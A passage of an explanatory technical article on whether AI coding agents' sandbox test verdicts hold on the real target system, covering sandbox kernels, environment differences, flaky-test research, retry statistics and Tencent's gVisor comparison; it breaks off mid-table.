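# When an AI agent's sandbox differs from the real system: how far its tests and checks can be trusted

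## What a sandbox verdict does and does not say

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands to a computer, reading the output and choosing the next command. Developers use agents to repair software, configure servers and analyse data. They usually start an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run commands and tests. The target system is the real system on which the agent's work will eventually run or act, such as a company's web servers. Somebody then has to decide, from what happened in the sandbox, whether the work will also function correctly on the target system.

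The evidence for that decision is usually a verdict, the pass or fail that a test, a grading script or the agent itself assigns to a piece of work. Every verdict comes from one environment. An environment divergence is any difference between the sandbox and the target system that can change what the agent observes or how a check comes out, and in practice there are nearly always several.

### How an agent acts, and why in a sandbox

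*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The program around the model sends it the user's request. The model outputs either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a directory, or a final message. After a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for one request. The cycle ends with the final message, typically a report that the work is done. The cycle itself has no step that tests this report. An agent may run tests before it stops, and this checking of its own work is self-verification.

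The agent learns about the system only through command output. If the sandbox returns an error that the target would not, the agent may write a workaround for a problem the target does not have. Differences between the sandbox and the target therefore affect the agent's work as well as the tests of that work. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, their account of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's sandbox platform, that sandboxes also keep their state from one command to the next. A package that the agent installs early on is still there when the final test runs, but it will be missing on the target unless someone records the installation.

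There are practical reasons to accept this distance. Agents can corrupt file systems, exhaust a machine's resources or interfere with neighbouring programs, which is why Huang and colleagues treat their execution as untrustworthy. The alternative is to ask a person to approve each command, but Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code warns of "approval fatigue", in which users who keep clicking "approve" pay less attention to what they approve. Training also requires many sandboxes. One unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about 3 million a day, and the training software turns their test results and exit codes into the reward from which the model learns.

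### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs make system calls to it to open files, start other programs or read the clock. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

A container packages a program with its own file system and gives it a restricted view of the machine. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) point out in *Firecracker* that the code inside still calls the host kernel directly, perhaps with some calls blocked. This makes compatibility good but security weaker, since *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape.

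A user-space kernel sits between a program and the host's kernel. gVisor, the best-known example, intercepts the program's system calls and handles them in its own code, which reimplements the Linux interface from scratch. When a program requests its process ID, gVisor looks it up in its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the call. The drawback is that a sandboxed program cannot use any kernel feature that gVisor's developers have not reimplemented.

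A microVM is a small virtual machine that runs its own real Linux kernel on simulated hardware. MicroVMs are usually built on Amazon's Firecracker, and *SideKernel* (2026) lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the commercial agent platforms that use it. Code inside a microVM never interacts directly with the host's kernel. But Firecracker relies on the host's scheduler and memory manager to handle contention between microVMs, and passes disk traffic through to the host, so a busy host can still slow a test down. Firecracker also omits much of what a physical machine has, including USB devices and a BIOS. For tasks that need a complete commercial operating system, such as Android, DeepSeek's platform uses full virtual machines, which require the most resources.

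A lighter option is Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which needs no container and limits the directories and network hosts an agent can reach. The agent works with the user's own files and installed programs, so the sandbox differs from the real system mainly in the agent's permissions.

How strongly a sandbox isolates an agent doesn't indicate how closely it resembles the target system. A microVM and gVisor both isolate better than a container, but a microVM runs a real Linux kernel, while gVisor imitates one.

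### Where sandbox and target can differ

The kernel is only the first layer. A working list has eight, and each can change a verdict without any change in the work.

- The kernel. A test of the file-synchronisation program Syncthing passed on ordinary Linux and failed under gVisor with the error "function not implemented". The cause was a missing system call for copying part of a file, which Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, traced and repaired.
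- Processor and memory limits. *daVinci-Env* (2026), a project that builds tasks for coding agents, gives each container four processor cores and 24 GB of memory. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, allowed 8 GiB, and on four JavaScript tasks the test processes overran it.
- The clock. Tan and colleagues found that gVisor and Linux differed in the starting value of one system clock and in how exactly a program sleeps for the time it asks for. A test that requires an operation to finish within a few milliseconds can turn on that.
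- The network. In the sample configuration that Huang and colleagues print, the sandbox can reach the public index of Python packages but not its JavaScript counterpart.
- Dependency versions, meaning the versions of other people's code on which a program relies. Several fixes that Ding and colleagues replayed needed a version of a library that one offline grading set-up did not hold. The fixes failed there and passed once the researchers supplied it.
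- Data. *Anchor* (2026) starts every run from the same prepared records in the business software Odoo. A real company's records have years of duplicates and exceptions in them.
- Credentials. In *Tracekit Box* (2026) the sandbox holds only a placeholder for each secret key, and a program on the host inserts the real key into approved requests. Other designs withhold keys altogether, so a command that would succeed on the target is refused in the sandbox.
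- Other users. A sandbox usually has one occupant. On a live system a colleague may edit the same file between the agent's reading of it and its writing.

Sometimes a sandbox replaces a whole service with a mock, a substitute written for testing. A mock imitates only the behaviour that its writer thought to include. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that administer servers, ran the real version-control program git in its containers but used a mock behind the tools that manage server clusters, because a real cluster was too heavy to start for each test.

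Opinions differ on how much these differences matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, judges that the environment typically has little effect on results unless it is broken or lets agents cheat, and that the software operating the agent matters more. Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between its most and least generously resourced set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Both statements concern average scores, which can stay the same while individual verdicts flip in both directions. Someone about to release a particular change depends on the verdict for that change.

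### How a benchmark grades a patch

Much of the evidence on sandbox verdicts comes from coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic grading. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most of them follow. It collected about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported problem and came with tests. The agent receives the problem report and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change.

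Grading now usually takes place in a container started from a task image, the stored file system for that task. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed on the old code and must now pass. They check whether the reported problem is fixed, and every task has at least one. Tests in the second group passed on the old code and must still pass. They check whether the patch broke anything else, and SWE-bench has a median of 51 of them per task. If any test in either group fails, the patch counts as unresolved.

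The tests themselves need to be checked, and this is done with the reference patch, the known correct solution, often called the gold patch. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, define it as the original developers' change minus the part that touches test files. *daVinci-Env* runs each task's tests twice during construction, once without the fix, when they must fail, and once with it, when they must all pass. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) reruns each candidate task three times and discards it if any test outcome changes, in order to remove flaky tests. These are tests that both pass and fail on unchanged code because of timing, test order or some other cause.

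Tasks that ask for something other than a patch are graded similarly. *Veritas* (2026) prints the contract for Terminal-Bench graders, which calls for a script that runs in the container after the agent finishes and returns exit code 0 for a pass. The script can check the files and settings the agent left behind, but not how the agent produced them. *TerminalWorld* (2026) validates such scripts with two trial runs. The reference solution must pass every test, which catches tests too rigid to accept a correct answer, and a run that does nothing must fail every test, which catches tasks already solved at the start.

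These precautions are sensible but limited. Ding and colleagues observe that a passing reference patch validates only that one solution, and that the same configuration may reject another good one. Every step also takes place inside the task image. Running a patch through the project's continuous integration (CI), the shared service that builds and tests every submitted change, would add a second, often more realistic environment, but it is still not the target system.

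### Repeatability and transfer

It helps to write the verdict as a function of three things:

V = f(w, e, c)

Here w is the work, e is the environment with all its layers, and c is chance, meaning whatever varies between runs even when nobody has changed anything. The formula separates two questions that a single "pass" combines.

When w and e are fixed and only c varies, the share of runs that pass is a number p(w, e) between 0 and 1. Repeatability is how often the same work gets the same verdict when rerun in the same environment, and it is high when p is close to 0 or 1. Two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Tan and colleagues describe a test of the website generator Jekyll that failed about one time in three in any environment. It passed only if another test had already loaded a component it needed, and the test program shuffled the order each time. With p at two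 thirds, two runs agree only five times in nine.

A sandbox verdict transfers if the same work would get the same verdict when moved from the sandbox e<sub>S</sub> to the target system e<sub>T</sub>. Transfer can fail in two ways. In a false pass, work passes in the sandbox but fails on the target system, which puts a defect into service. In a false failure, work fails in the sandbox but would succeed on the target system, which throws away good work and, in training, penalises the model for a correct solution.

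Reruns in the sandbox measure only p(w, e<sub>S</sub>). After a hundred passes in a row, one can be fairly confident that the failure rate there is below about 3 percent, because a higher rate would produce such a streak less than 5 percent of the time. No such calculation is available for p(w, e<sub>T</sub>). Even the sandbox can change between reruns, since an image rebuilt from the same instructions may pick up newer packages. The strict remedy is a reproducible build, which gives bit-for-bit identical output from the same source, instructions and declared environment.

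A sandbox verdict can be repeatable on one machine yet fail to hold on another. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 archived evaluations of coding agents six times each. In 23 of them, all six new verdicts contradicted the archived one. Seven of those 23, all on a single task from the web framework Django, passed every rerun on the first host, but the contradiction did not recur on a second host. The researchers could not isolate the cause. These were only seven cases in 1,929, and both hosts were test machines, so the finding shows that such verdicts exist but not how often a verdict changes between a sandbox and its target system.

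In an invented example, a billing program rejects due dates written with slashes, such as 2026/01/15, and an agent has to fix it. The agent's new code reads the date as midnight in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), converts that moment to the machine's local time and keeps only the date. The sandbox runs on UTC, so the conversion changes nothing and the test gets the correct date, 15 January. The target server runs on New York time. Midnight UTC on 15 January is 7 p.m. on 14 January in New York, so the code sets every such due date a day early.

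The test has no random element, so a hundred runs in the sandbox give a hundred passes, and p(w, e<sub>S</sub>) is 1 while p(w, e<sub>T</sub>) is 0. Validation would not have caught the problem, because the old code fails the test and a reference patch that never converts the time passes it, in UTC or any other time zone. One more run of the agent's patch, with the sandbox's clock set to New York time, would have exposed the fault. The opposite error is just as easy to construct. Suppose a second agent writes a correct fix that looks up New York in the system's time-zone database, but the slimmed-down task image has no such database. This fix would fail all hundred runs in the sandbox, though it would have worked on the server.

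## Repeating a check before believing it: what flaky-test studies show

The easiest thing to find out about a sandbox check is whether it gives the same result again. One starts a fresh copy of the same sandbox, puts the same finished work into it and runs the same checks, without needing a second machine or access to the target system. The agent is not rerun, since it would produce different work. The copy has to be fresh because files left by the first run can make the second one fail or hide a missing installation.

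Programmers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Over 15 months, Google's test system recorded about 1.6 million test failures a day, according to figures that Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014) obtained for *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*. Flaky tests caused about 73,000 of those daily failures, or 4.6 percent.

### Why unchanged code gives different verdicts

Luo and colleagues also compiled the list of causes that most later studies start from. They searched for "intermit" or "flak" in the change messages of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts more than 150 open-source projects. They then read 201 of the changes that seemed to fix a flaky test and settled on a cause for 161.

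The largest group, with 74 of the 161, is the asynchronous wait, in which a test starts something that takes time, such as a server, and does not wait properly for it to be ready. One test of the database HBase started a server, slept for two seconds and then checked that the server was online. The test failed whenever the server needed longer. The developers replaced the sleep with a call that waits until the server responds. A longer sleep would only have made the failure rarer, but 20 of the 74 repairs just added or lengthened a sleep.

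Concurrency accounts for another 32 cases, in which two threads (parts of one program running in parallel) access the same data in an order that causes a failure. In the data-warehouse program Hive, one thread read through a shared table while another might be changing it. In 10 of the 32 cases, the flaw was in the program being tested rather than in the test.

Test order is the next cause, with 19 cases. One test needs something that another test leaves behind, or fails because of it. Several tests of the storage system Hadoop read a file that one particular test wrote, although the test framework, JUnit, did not guarantee that this test would run first. Such a fault can look repeatable because the result stays the same as long as the framework runs the tests in the same order. Moving from Java 6 to Java 7 changed the order in which JUnit found tests, so a sandbox and a target system with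 different Java versions could produce different results for that reason alone.

The other causes were less common. Ten cases came from network problems, either lost connections or badly managed local ones. Five involved time, such as a test that fails if it is running at midnight UTC. Four involved randomness, including a test that failed only when a random one-byte number was 0, which happens in one run in 256 if all values are equally likely. The remaining causes were resource leaks, file access, rounding in decimal arithmetic, and collections that return their elements in no fixed order.

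The proportion of flaky tests due to each cause varies with the software. Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026), in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, used three language models to sort 559 reports of repaired flaky tests for SAP's database HANA. Concurrency was the most common cause at 23 percent, followed by timeouts at 16 percent, while asynchronous waits made up only 9 percent. The proportions may also differ for tests that agents write. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) scanned test code for risky patterns and flagged agents' tests more often than people's, at average rates of 0.435 and 0.301, mainly because agents made more use of random values and files. However, a flag only means that a test might be flaky, since nobody has yet seen it fail.

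### How many runs it takes

Suppose a check fails in a share q of runs, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If runs are independent, a test that fails with probability q has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) runs. For a test that fails 1 percent of the time, n is 298.07, so reaching 95 percent takes 299 runs.

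| Failure rate per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Chance that three runs all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 29 | 72.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 97.0% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99.7% |

Three runs, a common choice, will usually expose a check that fails about half the time but will usually miss one that fails much less often. The number of runs needed to expose a flaky check reliably is roughly 3 divided by its failure rate.

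It takes far fewer runs to show that a failure was intermittent than to show that a pass is stable. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues, 2021) reports the difference for tests whose flakiness does not depend on test order. Telling with 95 percent confidence whether a test was flaky took one rerun after a failure but about 170 runs after a pass, because flaky Python tests seldom fail. If a test fails one time in fifty, a rerun after a failure has a 98 percent chance of passing and revealing the flakiness, whereas a rerun after a pass will nearly always pass again. Someone about to accept an agent's work has seen a pass, so they need the larger number of runs to check whether it is stable.

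Small failure rates also add up across a suite. If each of 500 independent tests fails 0.1 percent of the time even when the work is correct, the chance that all of them pass is 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61 percent, so the suite fails in 39 percent of runs. A typical SWE-bench task uses 51 tests to check for new breakage. At the same failure rate, at least one of them would fail on a correct patch in about one run in twenty.

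Well-kept benchmarks are more stable. When Ding and colleagues reran their 1,929 archived evaluations three times under normal conditions, only two gave mixed verdicts, and both belonged to one task from the documentation tool Sphinx. Treating the evaluations as independent, they estimated with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.33 percent are unstable. But many evaluations shared a task and its tests. Counted by task, one of the 200 was unstable, and the upper limit rises to 2.35 percent. Their containers also had no network access, which removes one source of random variation.

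### Failures that arrive together

The figure of 39 percent assumes that the 500 tests fail for unrelated reasons. If instead they all depend on one server that is unreachable 0.1 percent of the time, all 500 fail together in 0.1 percent of runs, and the other runs are clean. The average number of failed tests per run is 0.5 in both cases, but unrelated failures are spread over many more runs.

Real suites are often closer to the second case. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records from other researchers, who had run the test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each. They deleted temporary files and restarted the machine between runs, and the whole exercise took more than five years of computing time. The records contain 810 flaky tests across 22 of the projects.

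Parry and colleagues compared the runs in which each pair of tests in a project failed. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the number of runs in which only one of the two tests failed, divided by the number in which at least one did. If one test fails in three runs, and the other fails in those three and two more, the distance is 2/5 = 0.4. A distance of 0 means the two always fail together. Grouping tests by this distance put 606 of the 810 flaky tests, or 75 percent, into 45 clusters with an average of 13.5 tests. In the storage project Alluxio, 113 of 116 flaky tests formed a single cluster.

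Coincidence cannot explain why such groups of tests fail together. Two login tests in the Ambari project each failed in 8 of the 10,000 runs, and the 8 runs were the same. If the tests had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.0064. Both tests had tried to connect to a server that refused the connection.

Four of the researchers read error messages from every cluster to find the causes. Networking contributed to 25 of the 45 clusters, and an external service or library to 14. In one Spring Boot cluster, the build seemed to install different versions of the Spring Framework before different runs, so the runs were not quite identical. Tests that left files behind accounted for 5 clusters. All the projects are in Java, and 12 of the 22 had no clusters that met the researchers' standard, so the average of 13.5 should not be assumed for any given suite.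 Still, twenty failing tests may be evidence of only one fault, and twenty passing tests may all have checked the same connection.

Reruns also reveal less when their failures share a cause that lasts longer than a run. Suppose a test needs a server that goes down once a month for seven hours, so the test fails about 1 percent of the time. Running it 299 times at random moments during the month gives a 95 percent chance of at least one failure. If all 299 runs take place within four hours on one afternoon, the chance is less than 2 percent, because those hours would have to overlap with the outage. Reruns can also make correct work look broken, since three quick retries during the outage will all fail.

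Parry and colleagues studied tests that fail in the same run, but did not examine whether failures cluster across runs. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. It followed 649 projects in OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, from June 2023 to June 2024, and found 29,911 failures where CI had also passed the same version of the change.

OpenStack projects share tests and the CI jobs that run them, so one unreliable test can delay work in many projects. 371 shared jobs were flaky in more than one project and produced 18,353 failures. Those 371 jobs affected 378 projects, about 55 percent of those that use the common CI system. Another 1,280 jobs were flaky in only one project and produced 11,558 failures. Of the 2,403 flaky tests found in more than one version of a change, 1,535 were flaky in several projects.

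Sandbox users can learn more from 1,105 tests that were flaky in some projects but stable in others. Xiao and colleagues traced the causes for 110 of these. Temporary events, such as a storage server outage or a briefly unavailable resource, contributed to 98. Differences in dependencies and in configuration each contributed to 23. Jobs also failed more often between their first and last recorded flaky failure than before or after. Some of that increase occurs because the period is defined to start and end with a failure, so the traced causes are better evidence that failures cluster in time. It makes sense to spread reruns over hours or days, and to count runs within one outage as a single observation.

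### What developers' own reruns reveal

Most projects never run anything 10,000 times. Their records consist of the reruns that developers asked for, so the statistics are easy to misread. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) has the largest recent collection, about 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. A build here is one run of a project's automated checks on GitHub's CI service.

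GitHub recorded reruns for 3.2 percent of the builds. Two thirds of those reruns were builds from first-time contributors, which GitHub holds until a maintainer approves them and then records as a second attempt. Developers chose to rerun the remaining 52,610 builds. In 35,634 of them (67.73 percent), at least one job both passed and failed.

Developers rerun a build when they distrust its outcome, so the two-thirds figure mostly shows how often they were right to, not what share of all failures are flaky. Proven flaky builds make up about 0.7 percent of all builds. This is a lower limit, because flakiness is proven only when a rerun gives a different result, and many builds are never rerun. Builds that passed by luck are undercounted the most, since few people have reason to rerun a build that passed.

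A single rerun would have missed many of the flaky builds, since 10,406 of them needed more than one before the outcome changed, and a few needed 20. Ge and Zhang also took a smaller set of failed jobs that had not passed when developers reran them, ran each up to ten more times, and found another 83 flaky ones. They then read the logs of 50 jobs that had failed all ten times and judged 4 of them to be flaky. Ten failures in a row are therefore strong evidence of a lasting fault, but an intermittent fault can also produce them.

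Flaky tests accounted for 65 percent of the flaky failures, network trouble for 15.8 percent, and problems fetching dependencies for 6.3 percent. Another 4.7 percent came from settings outside the code. In the 35 of these that the researchers examined closely, the most common causes were a missing label or approval on the change and a failed login, such as one caused by an expired access token. Those builds passed on a later attempt because somebody had changed the environment by adding the label or renewing the token, not by chance. Anyone who treats such a failure as flaky and retries it in a sandbox will miss a difference that may matter on the target system.

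### Flaky on one machine, steady on another

How much a test's verdict depends on chance can differ between environments. The clearest evidence comes from an evaluation of Shaker, a detection tool that runs a test while other programs load the processor and memory, in the hope that timing faults will show up sooner. In a set of Android applications, Shaker had found 95 percent of known flaky tests, compared with 37.5 percent for plain reruns. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (Leal, Silva and Teixeira, 2026) tested it on 137 Python tests that Gruber and colleagues had recorded as flaky on other machines, running each test 100 times with Shaker and 100 times without.

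Shaker exposed 51 tests as flaky and plain reruns exposed 49, a difference well within chance. More importantly, only 62 of the 137 tests (45.3 percent) both passed and failed at least once under either method. Of the other 75, 61 passed every run, 13 had runs cut short, and one failed every time.

The missing flakiness may have several causes. Some tests may fail too rarely, since a test that fails once in 200 runs has a 37 percent chance of passing 200 in a row. Leal and colleagues think more runs would recover few of the 61, but their data can't rule out that more runs would recover many. They also ran each test alone, whereas the original researchers ran whole suites, in which one test can disturb another. The change of machine may matter too. Among the 31 tests with a recorded cause, 13 of the 19 with random behaviour were flaky again, compared with 1 of the 6 that depend on the network.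 This could be because random behaviour is part of the program and the network is part of its surroundings, but there are too few cases to be sure.

The 45.3 percent figure is specific to the study because it comes from one workstation and from the minority of 952 candidate tests that the researchers could obtain and run under both methods. It also excludes tests that depend on the order in which tests run, the largest group in the Python records at 59 percent.

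The apparent conflict with Luo and colleagues, who judged 96 percent of their flaky tests to be independent of the platform, comes from a difference in what the two studies measured. Luo and colleagues read the code to assess whether a failure could occur on another operating system or other hardware, while Leal and colleagues recorded whether it did. Two threads can collide on any computer, but how often they do depends on its speed and on what else is running. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) concludes more generally that flakiness is not a fixed property of test code, and proposes predicting how likely a test is to fail in a given execution environment.

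Work that never fails in the sandbox may therefore still fail now and then on the target system.

### Retrying until something passes

Because flaky failures are common, many projects automatically rerun failed tests and accept the work if any attempt passes. Luo and colleagues describe this as the most common approach and report that Google reran a failing test up to ten times. SAP HANA's CI reruns each failing test three times. An agent that reruns a failed test and stops at the first pass applies the same rule, even if nobody intended it to.

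The retry rule works well when the test is at fault, but it often accepts work with an intermittent defect. Suppose an agent's patch contains a defect that appears in half of all runs. The rule rejects the patch only if all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 12.5 percent. The other 87.5 percent of the time, the patch is accepted and then fails for half its users. If acceptance required all three tries to pass, the same patch would be accepted only 12.5 percent of the time. Under the retry rule, a patch whose defect appears in one run in ten would be accepted 99.9 percent of the time.

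Such defects are common enough to matter. In the Apache study, 24 percent of the repairs to flaky tests changed the program under test, and 94 percent of those changes fixed a bug in it. By that count, more than a fifth of the flaky tests had exposed a real bug. Berndt and colleagues attributed only 6 percent of the SAP reports to defects in the tested application, but they gave each report a single cause, and they could equally well have classified a race between threads inside the database as a concurrency problem.

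A test's history of flakiness is also a poor guide to whether its latest failure is genuine. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) used CI records from Chromium, Google's browser project, to count 2,343 tests that had exposed a real fault in at least one build. A third of these were flaky in other builds, so a policy of ignoring known flaky tests would have ignored their genuine failures too. One OpenStack maintainer who answered Xiao and colleagues' questionnaire had seen many intermittent bugs enter the code because people "just kept blindly rechecking until they got lucky". Some of those bugs reached users' production systems.

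Retries can also let unreliable tests pass the checks meant to catch them. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline from the company Prime Intellect that retries a failed run of the reference patch up to ten times. A reference patch that passes only one run in ten still has a 65 percent chance of passing at least once in ten tries. If it does, the task enters the training set, where a model that writes an equally good solution will usually be marked wrong.

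Ding and colleagues handled a similar case differently. In a follow-up experiment on Go programming tasks, they had required in advance that the reference patch pass every baseline run on every eligible task. On one task it crashed in one of three runs. They reported the whole experiment as inconclusive rather than repeat the run or drop the task. This left them without a result, and they recommend screening out unstable tasks beforehand next time. But it kept the crash on record, and the same crash turned out to have caused the failures of the two accepted patches that had failed in the experiment.

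Retries are harmful mainly because the last result overwrites the earlier ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats a verdict as a permanent record, tied to the versions of the work and the checker and to the identity of the environment. A corrected piece of work gets a new identity and a new verdict. A retry rule along these lines could be as follows:

1. Fix the number of runs and the condition for acceptance before the first run. The table above shows what a given number can detect.
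2. Start each run in a fresh sandbox, vary the test order and the random seed, and spread the runs over time.
3. Record every attempt, including the failures, with the versions of the work and the tests, the task image, the host, the start time, the order, the seed and the log.
4. Report one of three results: all passed, all failed, or mixed. A later pass does not cancel an earlier failure, and a mixed result is not a pass.
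5. Set an attempt aside only if its log shows that the checks never reached the work, for example because the sandbox did not start. Keep its record, and limit how many attempts may be set aside.

When repeated runs of a check give mixed results, running the old code as well can help show whether the agent's work introduced the fault. The old and new runs should alternate so that a network outage affects both equally. If the old code passes all 20 of its runs and the new code fails 5 of 20, the agent's work is probably the cause, since chance alone would put all five failures on the new code only about 2 percent of the time. If both versions fail at similar rates, the fault was probably there before. When a test is new and the old code cannot pass it, a known correct solution, if one exists, can be run instead.

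## Running the same work in the sandbox and on an ordinary kernel

Rerunning a check in the sandbox can show that its result is stable, but not how much the result depends on the sandbox. The easiest way to learn more about this is to change one layer of the environment and run the check again. If the sandbox uses gVisor, the kernel is the obvious layer to start with, because gVisor imitates the Linux kernel while a plain container uses the real one.

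### How a paired run works

A paired run starts the same task image twice with the same patch and command, once under the sandbox's runtime (the program that starts and isolates a container) and once under a plain container's runtime. gVisor's runtime is runsc, plain containers usually use runc, and a single Docker option switches between them. The host machine, network access, processor and memory limits, random seed and test order should stay the same, since a change in any of them could also change the verdict.

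One run in each environment is not enough. The Jekyll test from the first section fails about one time in three in any environment. With one run in each, the chance that it fails in the sandbox and passes on the ordinary kernel is 1/3 × 2/3, or 22 percent, and that result would look like a fault in the sandbox. With three runs in each, the chance that all three sandbox runs fail and all three ordinary runs pass is about 1 percent. Consistent differences are therefore the ones to investigate first. If either environment gives mixed results, one has to compare failure rates, which takes many more runs.

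The comparison must also use exactly the same work on both sides. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, compared its own scoring with the official SWE-bench grader. It matched results by task and by a digital fingerprint of each patch, and left out tasks whose reference patch failed the official check. The two sets of results agreed on 2,811 of 2,822 patches, and ten of the eleven disagreements came from a single batch.

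Running the work on an ordinary kernel is a security risk because it exposes the host's kernel to agent-written code. That run belongs on a disposable machine that holds no secrets.

### Tencent's comparison

The largest published comparison of this kind, from April 2026, is by Tan and colleagues at Tencent, a Chinese technology company that trains agents in millions of gVisor sandboxes a day. These engineers operate the system they assessed and published their account on gVisor's blog, so they had an interest in a good result.

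Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 cases from ten collections of tasks under both gVisor and ordinary Linux. Before they repaired the faults they found in gVisor, 85.18 percent of the cases passed there. After the repairs, 86.91 percent passed, compared with 86.78 percent on ordinary Linux. They don't state whose solutions they tested, but the 100 percent pass rate on SWE-bench Verified under ordinary Linux suggests that they used the known correct ones.

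| Collection | Cases | Ordinary Linux | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes | Extra passes under gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% | about −23 |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% | about +94 |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% | −65 |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% | +37 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% | +49 |
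| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 90.15% | 90.97% | 90.97% | +6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% | −2 |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% | about +96 |

The last column shows the percentages as numbers of cases. The three collections missing from the table, all versions of SWE-bench, had equal totals in the sandbox and on the ordinary kernel after the fixes.

Multi-SWE-RL's pass rate rose most, by 6.3 percentage points, followed by Terminal-Bench 2's, which rose by 3.4 points, or only three tasks. SWE-smith's rose by 1.9 points, but it is by far the largest collection. Together, SWE-smith and Multi-SWE-RL accounted for about 91 percent of the roughly 1,280 additional passes. Many of the failures came from a few projects, such as the Python library trio, and one repair could fix hundreds of cases, so the 1,280 cases represent far fewer separate faults.

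### Tracing a difference to its cause

The Syncthing failure mentioned in the first section had two causes. gVisor lacked copy_file_range, the system call for copying part of a file, which made sixteen subtests fail. Another test opened a file with the option that empties it, then waited for notice of the change. Linux notifies programs watching the file of both the opening and the change, but gVisor reported only the opening, so the test timed out. After the engineers added the system call and the missing notice, the case passed consistently. It would still have failed with only one of the repairs, so a continued failure after a repair does not prove the repair wrong.

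The engineers discovered a wrong result from another system call, poll, after noticing that the processors in their evaluation cluster were unusually busy. No test had failed. In each agent's container, tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, used 96.6 percent of a processor core under gVisor and almost nothing on ordinary Linux.

Programs use poll to wait for events on open files or connections. The program passes the kernel a list in which each entry has one field for the events the program is waiting for and another for the kernel's result. Linux writes only to the result field, but gVisor also added two flags to the request field and wrote the whole entry back. The altered request fields prevented libevent, tmux's event-handling library, from removing closed files from the list. The next poll returned an error for the closed file immediately instead of waiting. Libevent then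 polled again and got the same error, and this loop kept the core busy. After the engineers made gVisor write only to the result field, tmux's processor use fell to zero. Comparing only verdicts could have missed this fault, so paired runs should also record running time, processor use and memory.

In a third case, gVisor only made an existing fault more likely. The test command for the Android version of the mail program Thunderbird told the build tool Gradle to delete old build files and run the tests with up to eight parallel workers. One part of the project could still be writing to its build directory when Gradle tried to delete that directory for another part. The build then stopped with the message "Unable to delete directory". This happened often under gVisor, where each system call takes longer, so the two operations are more likely to overlap.

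The failure also happened in five of seven runs on ordinary Linux, so the fault was in the build. Seven runs are too few to measure how much more likely gVisor made the failure, because they are consistent with a true rate on ordinary Linux of anywhere from about 29 to 96 percent. But a single run on ordinary Linux could easily have passed, and the engineers might then have searched for a nonexistent bug in gVisor. They fixed the build by deleting the old files in one command and running the tests in another.

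The Jekyll test failed under gVisor and passed on ordinary Linux by chance, because its result depends on the random order in which the tests run. The test supplies a setting as a Ruby symbol, but Jekyll's code compares it with a string, so the test can't load the component it needs and relies on an earlier test to have loaded it. Using the same random seed for both runs would have given them the same order and most likely the same result.

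Tan and colleagues had AI agents analyse thousands of differing cases, then studied more than 100 of them in depth. Besides bugs and missing features in gVisor, they found clock differences, races like Gradle's, configuration differences and faulty tests. They conclude that most apparent compatibility problems are not gVisor's fault, but they give no count for each cause. However, before the repairs, about 1,190 fewer cases passed on gVisor than on ordinary Linux, and changes to gVisor seem to have removed most of that difference. Faulty tests and races may account for many of the separate problems, but bugs and missing features in gVisor probably caused most of the cases that failed only there.

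### Equal totals can hide different verdicts

After the fixes, the overall pass rates under gVisor and on ordinary Linux differed by only 0.13 percentage points, or about 96 cases. Four collections passed more often under gVisor and three passed less often, so their differences partly cancelled in the overall rates. Adding up the sizes of those differences shows that at least 270 cases had different verdicts. The true number could be much higher, because opposite changes can also cancel within a collection, including the three whose totals were equal.

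An invented set of 1,000 paired cases shows what a report should contain.

| | Passes on ordinary kernel | Fails on ordinary kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in sandbox | 840 | 30 |
| Fails in sandbox | 30 | 100 |

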